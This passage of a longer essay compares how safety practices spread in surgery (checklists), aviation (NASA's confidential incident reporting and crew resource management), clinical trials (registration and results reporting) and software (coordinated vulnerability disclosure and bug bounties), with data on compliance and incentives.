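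Facey and colleagues studied one hospital between 2017 and 2019, so they cannot show what happened across the province in 2010. Recordings from other countries suggest the problem is common, though. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' records. The records showed 89% of checklist items as completed, while the video showed 47%. Even the most thorough team completed only 72%. The researchers counted an item only if someone mentioned it aloud at the right time, so they missed any silent checks. But the staff had agreed to be recorded and may have been more careful than usual.

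Compliance that exists only on paper also makes a safety practice harder to evaluate. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% among those patients and did not fall among the rest. The checklist may not fully explain this difference, because teams are more likely to skip steps in an emergency, when patients are already in greater danger. If hospitals record nearly every operation as compliant, researchers cannot make the comparison at all.

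### Surgeons' standing and the limits of coaching

Some surgeons resist checklists that take about a minute to complete. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a former surgeon who became a leading advocate of patient safety, recalls that he used to write the steps of unfamiliar operations on a small card and memorise them the night before, but never thought to pin the card to the wall. Surgeons feel they must project confidence, and he thinks many see a checklist as a threat to their status. The safe act carries a stigma, like the ridicule that hockey players feared. Status may also explain a finding from a Belgian hospital that Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss in *Mining the Gap*. Across 212 recorded blood-vessel procedures, more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist.

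Hierarchy also limits what a committed minority can do. The players in Centola and colleagues' naming game were equals, so a quarter of them could change the group's convention. In an operating theatre, four nurses who want to hold the final discussion can't if the surgeon has left the room. Leape adds that patients bear almost all the consequences of medical errors, whereas a pilot's mistake endangers the pilot too.

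Gawande distinguishes three ways to change such habits. Hospitals can ask staff to do something, or order them to do it, which he thinks produces "mere compliance". Or they can make it what people do even when no one is watching, and for that he recommended sending mentors to work alongside staff. He and his colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of a childbirth checklist at 120 health centres in northern India, published in 2017. After two months of coaching, birth attendants carried out 73% of the essential practices, compared with 42% at centres without coaching. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. The rate of deaths and serious complications was about 15% in both groups.

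## Aviation: reporting one's own mistakes

The nurses who ticked every box on the surgical checklist had learned that an honest record would cause them trouble. Pilots once had reason to keep quiet about their errors too, because the authority that wanted their reports could also suspend their licences. Since 1976, however, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have voluntarily sent more than 2.3 million safety reports to a government office, many of them about the writer's own mistakes.

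### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. The plane was at 7,000 feet when a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12, according to *Boeing 727-231*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation and runs its air traffic control. The crew thought this allowed them to descend to 1,800 feet at once, but that altitude was safe only nearer the airport. The plane hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

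In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the crew's early descent as the probable cause, but it also criticised the FAA for not responding to long-standing concerns about what pilots and controllers were each responsible for after such a clearance.

The investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, the United pilots were flying at night and discovered their error only after landing. But *Early Warning*, another history of incident reporting, says they saw the mountain in good weather and corrected their course. The crew told United through its new internal reporting programme, and the company warned all its pilots. TWA's pilots were not told because airlines had no channel for sharing such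 warnings.

The idea of reporting incidents was already more than thirty years old. William Reynard, a former director of the system that grew out of the crash, traces it to the early 1940s in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. He writes that the early schemes produced less than their founders had hoped because people were reluctant to report their own errors to an authority that could discipline them.

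### A promise that pilots could not check

In May 1975 the FAA started its own scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting Program. People who reported an incident promptly would escape disciplinary action unless the incident involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The FAA also promised not to use the information against anyone who provided it.

Pilots and others in aviation soon voiced misgivings. The FAA was asking them to report their own mistakes, but it also wrote the rules and punished people who broke them. A pilot could not check that an inspector who read his report would not use it against him. Saying nothing was safer, since often nobody outside the cockpit knew that anything had gone wrong.

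The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it wanted the data for its research on human error. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, sixteen months after the crash. Pilots no longer had to trust the FAA to ignore their names, because NASA would not pass them on. The FAA still funds the system and provides the legal protection, while NASA manages it, according to a NASA presentation (2021).

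### How a report is handled

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. Of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026, pilots sent 69%, flight attendants 15% and air traffic controllers 3%. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. Name and address go on a section at the top, the identification strip.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
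3. The analysts choose some reports for closer study and may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. Staff delete anything that could identify a person or company, and return the date-stamped strip to the reporter. NASA later destroys the original report.
5. Analysts classify what went wrong, and the anonymous account enters a public database.

After the fourth step, the reporter has proof of filing and NASA can no longer identify them. This secrecy prevents analysts from investigating. Reynard explains that they may not contact anyone else to confirm or refute a report, so each entry is one person's version of events.

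The protection has two parts, which Reynard calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against someone. Transactional immunity covers violations that the FAA discovers in some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
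- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to hold the licence;
- the FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

If a pilot drifts from her assigned altitude by mistake and a controller notices, she can keep her licence by showing the FAA the strip that proves she reported it. The strip won't protect her if she left the altitude deliberately or waited three weeks to report it.

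Neither protection covers reports of accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports, with names, to the NTSB or the Department of Justice and tells the reporter it has done so. A pilot therefore can't use the system to avoid responsibility for a crash.

The FAA narrowed the original waiver of penalties in July 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters needed it at all. Reynard thinks the change saved the system, because a regulator under pressure to enforce its rules would eventually have abolished the more lenient version. He also thinks a reporting system could survive without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

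Reporters also need to see that somebody reads what they send. In Reynard's time, NASA returned each strip with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and an issue of *Callback*, a monthly newsletter of lessons from other people's reports. Some reports lead to small repairs. After a report in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA can only tell the airport or the FAA about such problems, not order changes.

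### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The first three months brought 1,464 reports, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, so the narrower waiver did not stop people from reporting. The figures for 2014 to 2023 come from NASA's briefing, and the average for 2025 comes from AIN (2025), an aviation news service.

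| Year | Reports received (rounded) |
|---|---|
| First years | about 3,000 |
| 1997 | about 32,000 |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2015 | 92,200 |
| 2016 | 92,000 |
| 2017 | 94,300 |
| 2018 | 99,000 |
| 2019 | 107,900 |
| 2020 | 65,700 |
| 2021 | 85,500 |
| 2022 | 95,500 |
| 2023 | 106,100 |
| 2025 | about 11,000 a month |

NASA took 25 years to receive its first half a million reports and less than 23 years to receive the next million and a half. It generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

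The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. If pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report 10% of them, NASA receives 100 reports. If they make 800 the next year but report 20%, it receives 160, so reports rise by 60% even though errors fall by a fifth.

Other records suggest that something similar has happened recently. Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* cites FAA figures showing that the average monthly number of reports grew by about a quarter between 2023 and 2025, while runway incursions fell from 33 to 30 per million take-offs and landings. A runway incursion is when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. The article adds that accidents in civil aviation fell from 6.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to 4.5 in 2024. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy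 Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called the 2023 surge in reports a sign of a healthy safety culture.

Trust in NASA may not be the only reason for the rise. People can now file online, and many airlines forward reports from their own internal programmes. The number of reports also depends on air traffic. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic kept most people from flying. Because nobody knows how many errors go unreported, we cannot tell when, or whether, most pilots began to report theirs.

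Companies and journalists still treat the reports as a measure of danger. AviatorDB's *Federal Data Shows 61% Surge in Near-Misses* (2026), a data company's press release, draws largely on ASRS reports and describes a surge in near-collisions since 2019 and a 23-fold rise in mentions of controllers' workload. American air traffic control is short of staff, so some of the increase may be real, but people may also have become more willing to report near-collisions or mention workload. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. When a charter-aviation safety group saw fewer reports of rule violations in its own programme in 2025, it warned that employees might be taking part less.

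The reports are more useful as a list of hazards, since a single report can reveal a faulty chart, but someone has to act on them. NASA issued one alert for every 11 reports in the system's first three months, and about one for every 440 in 2023. People may now be reporting more trivial or familiar problems, or the analysts may be unable to keep up. A former director of the system told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that its funding had been flat since 1997 and only about 20% of reports were then going through full processing.

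In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan Airport, killing 67 people. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that a National Academies review found the FAA and the army had not done enough beforehand to identify and address recurring collision risks. The NTSB had criticized the FAA for similar failings after the crash of Flight 514, before the country had a national reporting system.

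### Teaching junior crew to challenge captains

A report can warn other crews afterwards, but a crew member who speaks up in time may prevent the accident. On 28 December 1978, United Flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. The NTSB blamed the captain's failure to accept input from his junior crew and the flight engineer's lack of assertiveness.

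The next year, NASA held a workshop for airlines, where its researchers argued that most of the human errors behind airline crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. Many of the airlines left determined to train their crews in these skills, which became known at the workshop as cockpit resource management (CRM). Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), psychologists at the University of Texas, describe what followed in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*.

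United started the first comprehensive American course in 1981, with help from consultants who trained corporate managers. Pilots analysed their own management styles and learned that captains should be less authoritarian and junior crew more assertive. Some exercises had nothing to do with flying, such as a game called "Lost on the Moon", in which players ranked supplies for survival. Most pilots accepted the early courses, but some called them "charm school" or an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

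By 1986 a growing number of airlines around the world had courses in cockpit resource management (CRM). Delta and others began to teach more about flight operations, and the name changed to "crew resource management". Pilots liked these courses better, though some still complained of "psycho-babble". In 1990 the FAA offered airlines more freedom over how they trained pilots if they gave every crew CRM training and practice in full simulated flights. Most major American airlines were moving to this scheme by the late 1990s. The FAA used its control over training to spread a practice that airlines had started voluntarily.

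Airline accidents are too rare to show whether CRM prevents them, so Helmreich and colleagues measured attitudes and behaviour instead. They surveyed pilots before training, just afterwards and several years later. In general, attitudes to command and communication improved after the course. At two major airlines whose training had not emphasised how stress affects pilots, attitudes on that subject barely changed, which suggests that the teaching itself made a difference. Observers on ordinary flights also saw crews behave as the training intended, at least where it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. This is better evidence than a simulator test, because a pilot can follow the training in front of an examiner and then go back to old habits.

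Acceptance of CRM's basic ideas slipped over the following years, even among pilots who took refresher courses. Helmreich and colleagues suspected that managers and examiners had failed to support the training, and that airlines had diluted it by extending it to other staff. Crews also seemed to have forgotten the training's purpose. When asked what CRM was, they typically said it helped them work together better, without mentioning errors.

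A small group of pilots at every airline rejected crew resource management (CRM) altogether. Their colleagues and managers knew who they were and called them "cowboys" or "drongos", but extra training did little to change them. The nicknames show that ignoring one's crew had acquired some stigma, though not enough to stop these pilots. A captain who resents correction may also silence a junior officer who would have challenged another captain.

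American courses were even less effective abroad. Junior officers in countries where people defer strongly to authority were reluctant to question a captain for fear of seeming disrespectful. But courses were also less effective when one American airline bought them from another, so national culture was not the only obstacle.

Pilots' pride in their own resilience also discouraged them from reporting mistakes. In surveys around the world, most believed that a truly professional pilot could leave personal problems behind and make decisions as well in an emergency as on a normal flight. For someone who believes this, admitting a mistake means admitting to being unprofessional. Helmreich and colleagues, who helped to develop crew resource management (CRM) as well as study it, therefore wanted courses to teach that errors are inevitable and that good crews catch them. They also urged airlines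 not to punish honest errors. American Airlines' confidential reporting programme, which followed this approach, received nearly 6,000 reports in two years.

### Conditions that are hard to copy

Pilots share the danger with their passengers, whereas surgeons, as Leape pointed out, do not share it with their patients. Even a selfish crew member therefore has a reason to speak up, because a co-pilot who doesn't mention a mountain ahead may die in the crash. Crews also have a reason to read about other crews' errors.

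It also helped that a single regulator, the FAA, licensed every pilot in the country and could promise them all the same protection with one policy. A doctor may have to answer to an employer, a licensing board and the courts, and none of these can promise that the others won't punish an honest admission.

Representatives of the people who would file reports sat on the advisory committee that helped design ASRS, and then recommended it to their unions. Airlines' internal programmes generally rest on an agreement between the company, the pilots' union and the FAA. According to Duke's *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2001), British Airways developed its reporting software with the British pilots' union. Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that when some people feared cuts to ASRS in 2025, an American pilots' association encouraged its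 members to send the government comments supporting the programme. Workers without strong organisations have nobody to negotiate protection for those who report mistakes, or to defend it later.

Crashes are also hard to hide. The deaths on Flight 514 led to a public investigation, which uncovered the earlier near miss and prompted calls for confidential reporting. Infections that develop after patients leave hospital rarely attract the same attention, and neither do many failures inside private companies.

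An independent body that collects reports is easier to copy than these conditions. Britain set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1982 and Canada did so in 1985, and NASA now runs one for American railways. But a company that collects reports only from its own staff may suppress those that would embarrass it or help a competitor. AI companies face the same temptation when they report incidents with their own models. United had warned its own pilots about the approach to Dulles, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew who later crashed on the same approach.

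## Clinical trials: registering studies and publishing results

Doctors can miss a warning when a drug company or university does not publish a trial's results. In 2005 a group of medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered, and one registry grew by 73% in under five months. In 2007 Congress required researchers to post their results or face large fines, but many ignored the law, and the regulator has not yet fined anyone.

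### What doctors don't see

Doctors usually judge a treatment by all the trials they can find, so a weak drug can look strong if the disappointing trials are missing. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues measured this effect for 12 antidepressants, using the files that companies had given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's reviewers had judged 38 of 74 trials favourable, and the companies and researchers published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, they left 22 unpublished and wrote up 11 as if the results had been favourable. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% according to the FDA's reviewers.

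Missing results can also hide harm. According to Sim and Detmer's *Beyond Trial Registration* (2005), GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit alleging that it had suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Results also go missing when nobody means to hide them, because researchers and editors find inconclusive trials dull.

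A public register shows that a trial exists, so others can ask what happened to it, though it can't make anyone publish results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, describes almost forty years of growing calls to deal with unpublished trials and selective reporting. These calls achieved little at first. A 1997 law led to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but companies had to register only trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, and many did not comply. According to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the FDA found that between May and July 2004 the industry had registered only 66% of the trials it was required to. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had registered 95% of those it funded.

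### The journal editors' deadline

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that researchers would have to register clinical trials to publish them in its members' journals. *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) set out the terms in all 11 journals at once. Researchers had to register a trial before the first patient joined if enrolment began after 1 July 2005. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. The entry had to state the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main result by which the researchers would judge the treatment.

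Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) report in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the registry grew from 13,153 trials on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. It had gained about seven trials a day over its first five years, but it gained about 66 a day during those months. By the time Zarin, Ide and colleagues (2007) wrote *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*, the registry held 36,249 trials, so it had gained at least 23 a day since October 2005.

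Two other things had changed before the editors' deadline, but they do not explain why registrations rose so sharply just before it. In October 2004 the registry stopped limiting itself to certain kinds of trial, according to the National Library of Medicine, which runs it. In January 2005, after the scandals over paroxetine and the painkiller Vioxx, industry associations endorsed voluntary registration. The surge was sharpest at universities, whose researchers most need to publish, as Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality*. Registrations at a new Japanese registry also peaked around September 2005, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. They then dropped below 40 a month for about two and a half years, so some of the Japanese researchers may have been registering a backlog of trials rather than starting to register trials routinely.

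The registry's growth does not show what share of all trials researchers registered, because nobody had a complete list of the unregistered ones. It therefore gives only a rough estimate of how quickly practice changed after the rule was announced. Registration went from patchy to common within about a year of the announcement, after about two decades of appeals.

### Why eleven journals were enough

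The editors were acting as gatekeepers, bodies that control something people need, such as publication or market access, and can require a practice in return. University researchers need publications to win posts and grants, and drug companies want articles in respected journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their products.

Eleven journals can publish only a small fraction of the world's trials, but their rule influenced many more because researchers had to decide whether to register before they knew their results. Suppose a researcher thinks her trial has a 5% chance of producing something *The Lancet* would publish. Registering only takes filling in a form, but if she doesn't do it and the trial turns out to be important, it will be too late to register. Almost anyone with even a slight hope of publishing in a leading journal therefore had a reason to register. *Update on Trials Registration*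 (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) reports that many other journals had adopted the policy by May 2005.

The common deadline also reduced a disadvantage of registering first. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, says that the industry and researchers at first resisted registration as burdensome and bad for competition. A company that registered alone would show its plans to rivals without seeing theirs, much as a hockey player who alone wore a helmet gave his opponents an edge. Once every company had to register, each could also see its rivals' plans.

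Enforcement took the editors very little effort. Authors had to supply a registration number when they submitted a paper, so the editors did not have to search for unregistered trials.

### A law without fines

The editors' rule covered only registration. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 also required the people responsible for many trials of drugs and medical devices to post a summary of the results, good or bad, on ClinicalTrials.gov. They generally have one year from the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. Officials did not issue detailed rules until 2016, and the first results under those rules were due in early 2018. According to an FDA presentation, anyone who fails to correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day.

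Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of the University of Oxford tested compliance in a 2020 *Lancet* study. They used the registry's data to identify every trial covered by the rules with results due between March 2018 and September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 41% had results submitted on time and 64% had them by the end of the study. The 64% figure would have risen with a longer wait, because some of the late results were only a few weeks overdue. But the on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

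The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals. Organisations that ran many trials also did far better than those that ran few, which suggests that many results were missing because nobody had the job of posting them. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results, similarly argues in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* that deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers gain little by reporting a treatment that failed.

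The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By July 2026, the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed only eight notices and no fines for any of them. Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* reports that the agency sent two more letters in October, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex. Trial sponsors had even less reason to expect a penalty than British drink-drivers did in the 1970s.

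One difficulty is that the FDA has to study each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it. In March 2026 it tried a less laborious approach, emailing more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. TranspariMED, which had suggested the idea, expects the emails to get hundreds of missing results published, because similar reminders from European regulators had worked. Christopher Morten, a law professor who helped to petition the FDA for fines, feared that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

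In April 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the registry. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two methods identify the covered trials differently, and neither figure shows how many results arrived on time. Both are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019, but this is weak evidence that researchers have become more diligent, because the older trials have had years longer to report results.

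The FDA may have more influence when it requests a particular study as part of approving a company's drug. According to RAPS's *Study*, a summary of research published in July 2026, companies completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs, and most of the results became public. These companies deal with the agency repeatedly and have a product to protect, whereas a university team may never need the FDA again.

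### Naming those who don't report

Goldacre argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015) that outsiders should audit reporting and hold individuals accountable for missing results. His group at Oxford launched a public TrialsTracker for the American law in February 2018. Its site, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* (Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science), lists overdue trials by name, ranks the organisations responsible and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. Naming alone had not produced a steady improvement in the tracker's first year and a half, which DeVito and colleagues' study covers.

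Naming sponsors with overdue results seems to have worked better in Britain, where Members of Parliament took it up. In January 2014 the Public Accounts Committee criticised the withholding of trial results from doctors and researchers. The government had by then spent £424 million on Tamiflu, a flu drug, and independent reviewers had struggled to obtain its full trial data. Four years later Goldacre's group published a tracker for the European register. It showed that companies had posted results for 68% of their due trials, and universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors for only 11%. The Commons Science and Technology Committee then held an inquiry, and in January 2019 its chairman wrote to universities and hospital trusts about their missing results. Unlike a website, the committee could also summon vice-chancellors to explain the figures in public. Many universities posted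 overdue results on the register after the chairman's letter.

The improvement did not extend to every register. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that by October 2020 the universities it studied had posted no summary results there for 1,468 completed trials, about 90% of those whose results were due by international standards. The American law clearly covered only four of these trials, and neither British nor European law required universities to post the rest on that register. Some of the trials had probably appeared in journals. Still, the contrast suggests that universities focused mainly on the register that MPs were watching.

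Britain has since turned the expectation into law. New clinical trial regulations took effect on 28 April 2026 and require sponsors of medicine trials to register them publicly, publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's end and offer participants a plain-language version. Sponsors of trials that ended after that date have until at least the spring of 2027 to publish results, so it is too early to measure compliance. Registration should be easier to secure. Every medicine trial needs ethical approval, even if its sponsor has no interest in publishing, and the Health Research Authority, which oversees that approval, began registering new medicine trials automatically in 2022.

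### Late, vague and altered entries

A register helps readers detect selective reporting only if researchers commit to a specific outcome in advance. Suppose the makers of a useless drug measure 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so makers who can choose their primary outcome afterwards will usually be able to report that the drug worked.

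Many early entries left that choice open. In May 2005, De Angelis and colleagues complained that some companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, and warned that they would reject uninformative registrations. By October, the share of industry trials with such vague names had fallen from 10% to 2%. But companies left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the 2,670 trials they registered between May and October, and many of the outcomes they did enter were vague. Like the ticked boxes on surgical checklists, these entries met the requirement only on paper.

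Researchers also often registered trials late or not at all. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials in ten leading journals and found that 28% were unregistered, although most such journals were by then supposed to require registration. Late registration was still common a decade after the deadline. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered only 64% of these before the trial began. They posted summary results in the registry for 46%, though they reported results somewhere within five years for 81%.

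Some researchers registered a primary outcome properly but published a different one. Mathieu and colleagues found this in 31% of adequately registered trials. Where they could judge the effect of the change, it usually favoured a statistically significant result. In 2015 Goldacre's group checked 67 new trials in five leading journals against their registry entries or earlier protocols. On average, the researchers reported 58% of the outcomes they had specified and added about five others without saying so. The group sent the journals 58 letters pointing out the errors, and the journals published 23. Four of the five journals had signed the 2004 announcement making registration a condition of publication, but their editors did not reliably compare registry entries with articles.

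### Which parts other rules can copy

Gatekeepers outside medicine could copy several features of the editors' rule. People had to disclose their trials before they knew whether the results would embarrass them, and everyone had the same deadline. The register was public and had standard fields, so outsiders could find missing or altered entries without special access, as Oxford's trackers do, although someone still has to read the entries.

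The speed of the change depended more on researchers' need to publish. That need also gives journals leverage when they ask authors to declare their use of AI, but an organisation that never submits an article can ignore them. For the same reason, editors could not have solved the problem of missing results. They could demand registration because most researchers starting a trial still hoped for a good result to publish. Once a trial has failed and its sponsor has decided not to write it up, editors receive no manuscript and cannot insist on seeing the results. Funders and ethics committees keep their leverage for longer, because most researchers who leave one trial unpublished will need money and approval for the next.

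## Software: reporting security flaws and encrypting web traffic

Outsiders can find flaws in software by examining it, so software companies have less control over bad news than drug companies, which usually hold the only copy of the results from failed trials they don't publish. Some software companies used to threaten people who reported flaws, but many now publish instructions for reporting them, and some pay for reports. That change has taken more than thirty years and is still incomplete. Encryption spread faster, going from a minority of web page loads to nearly all of them in about five years, and most users didn't have to do anything.

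### The dispute over publishing flaws

In November 1988 a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can exploit. The centre passed each report to the vendor, the company responsible for the software, and usually published nothing until the vendor had a fix. This was an early form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the details become public once users can protect themselves.

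Vendors could take as long as they liked to fix a flaw, since few customers knew about it. Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, gave people who found flaws an alternative to waiting. Its members posted full details, sometimes without warning the vendor. They argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, that system administrators needed the details to defend their machines, and that vendors acted only when publicity embarrassed them. Their opponents replied that publication also helped attackers who had not known. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called publishing such details "information anarchy".

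Some vendors threatened researchers with legal action. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard warned a group of researchers that they could face prison under copyright and computer-crime law after one of them published a flaw in its software. The company backed down within days, but a researcher without a lawyer could not count on a vendor doing so. Reporting a flaw privately meant giving one's name to a company that might sue, so posting it anonymously was often safer.

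Advocates of publication were at least right that it pushed vendors to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a vendor with an unfixed flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. The CERT centre had already accepted part of the advocates' argument in 2000, when it announced that it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix.

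### How a deadline changes a vendor's incentives

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and then publishes the details even if there is none. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date, and many fixes took over six months while some never came.

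An example with invented figures shows why a deadline matters. Suppose it costs a vendor $100,000 to fix a flaw within 90 days, because engineers must drop other work, but only $40,000 to fix it in next year's version. If the flaw becomes public before the fix, the vendor loses another $600,000 in emergency work and lost customers. A vendor that expects the finder to stay silent saves $60,000 by waiting. If it expects the finder to publish with probability *p*, waiting carries an expected loss of *p* × $600,000, so it should fix the flaw within 90 days if *p* is above 10%.

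A finder who threatens to publish a flaw after 90 days must convince the vendor that the threat is real. Publishing an unfixed flaw may expose users to attack, so a considerate finder will be tempted to give the vendor another month. Vendors know this and can ask for one. Google's Project Zero therefore made its rule almost automatic. It allows 14 extra days only if the vendor commits to releasing a fix within them, and its policy page lists ten exceptions among 2,103 cases. A vendor was also unlikely to deter Google by threatening to sue.

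Between February 2015, when the extra 14 days became available, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. They missed the deadline for only 60. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, also published the average time to a fix:

| Average days to fix, by year of report | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
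| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Others | 63 | 54 | 29 |
| All | 67 | 54 | 52 |

The average had been about 80 days in 2018. But the improvement after 2019 came mostly from the "others", a changing group of vendors that each received few reports. If each group's share of the reports had stayed at its 2019 level, the "others" would account for about nine days of the fourteen-day improvement. Schoen warns that the team may simply have been examining different products by 2021. Apple and Microsoft each became only seven to nine days faster.

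Progress since then has been slight. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public log, shows that by 3 November 2026 vendors had dealt with 57 of the flaws reported that year, in 48 days on average. Another 44 were still open and within their deadlines, so the final average may be higher. The deadline does not guarantee a fix, since six flaws were overdue, including five in Android or Pixel products made by Google, which employs the Project Zero team.

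### What the deadline leaves out

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws helps attackers little, because turning one into a working attack takes skills that would let them find others anyway. This is the judgement of the people who set the policy, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The team has acknowledged two other drawbacks. Willis (2020), who managed the team, worried that haste encouraged vendors to patch the reported symptom and leave the cause. Some vendors have also given Project Zero's reports priority over reports from people who set no deadline. Part of the gain in speed may therefore come from delaying fixes for other flaws, some of them possibly more serious.

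A fix also protects users only once they install it. When a chip maker repairs its code, phone makers still have to include the repair in an update and customers have to accept it. Since July 2025 Project Zero has tried to shorten this delay by announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects. Willis (2025) explains that companies that use the product in their own can then ask about a fix, while the details stay secret and the 90 days continue to run.

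AI has made it harder to keep security flaws secret. In an exchange on an Openwall mailing list in April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models (Greg, 2026). If many people are searching with similar tools, several may find the same flaw within days. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who agreed with Linux distributors to stay silent for five days, but others published the same kind of flaw within hours. A 90-day deadline was meant to hurry vendors, but in such cases attackers may exploit the flaw before the deadline passes.

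### Governments invite the hackers

Companies began paying for reports of security flaws before governments did. Netscape offered rewards in 1995, and Microsoft, long a critic of full disclosure, followed in 2013. In April 2016 the US Defense Department let outsiders look for flaws in some of its public websites in a trial called Hack the Pentagon. About 1,400 people registered, and in less than a month they found 138 flaws that qualified for payment. The trial cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the finders. After the American military paid hackers to test its websites, other organisations found it harder to argue that doing so was reckless.

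Later that year the department published a standing policy that told anyone how to report a flaw and promised not to take legal action against people who followed its rules. Such a promise, called a safe harbour, removes a deterrent to honest reporting, as the FAA's protection does for pilots. In September 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to publish reporting policies within six months and promise not to take legal action against people who tested their systems in good faith. They had two years to extend the policies to all their internet-facing systems.

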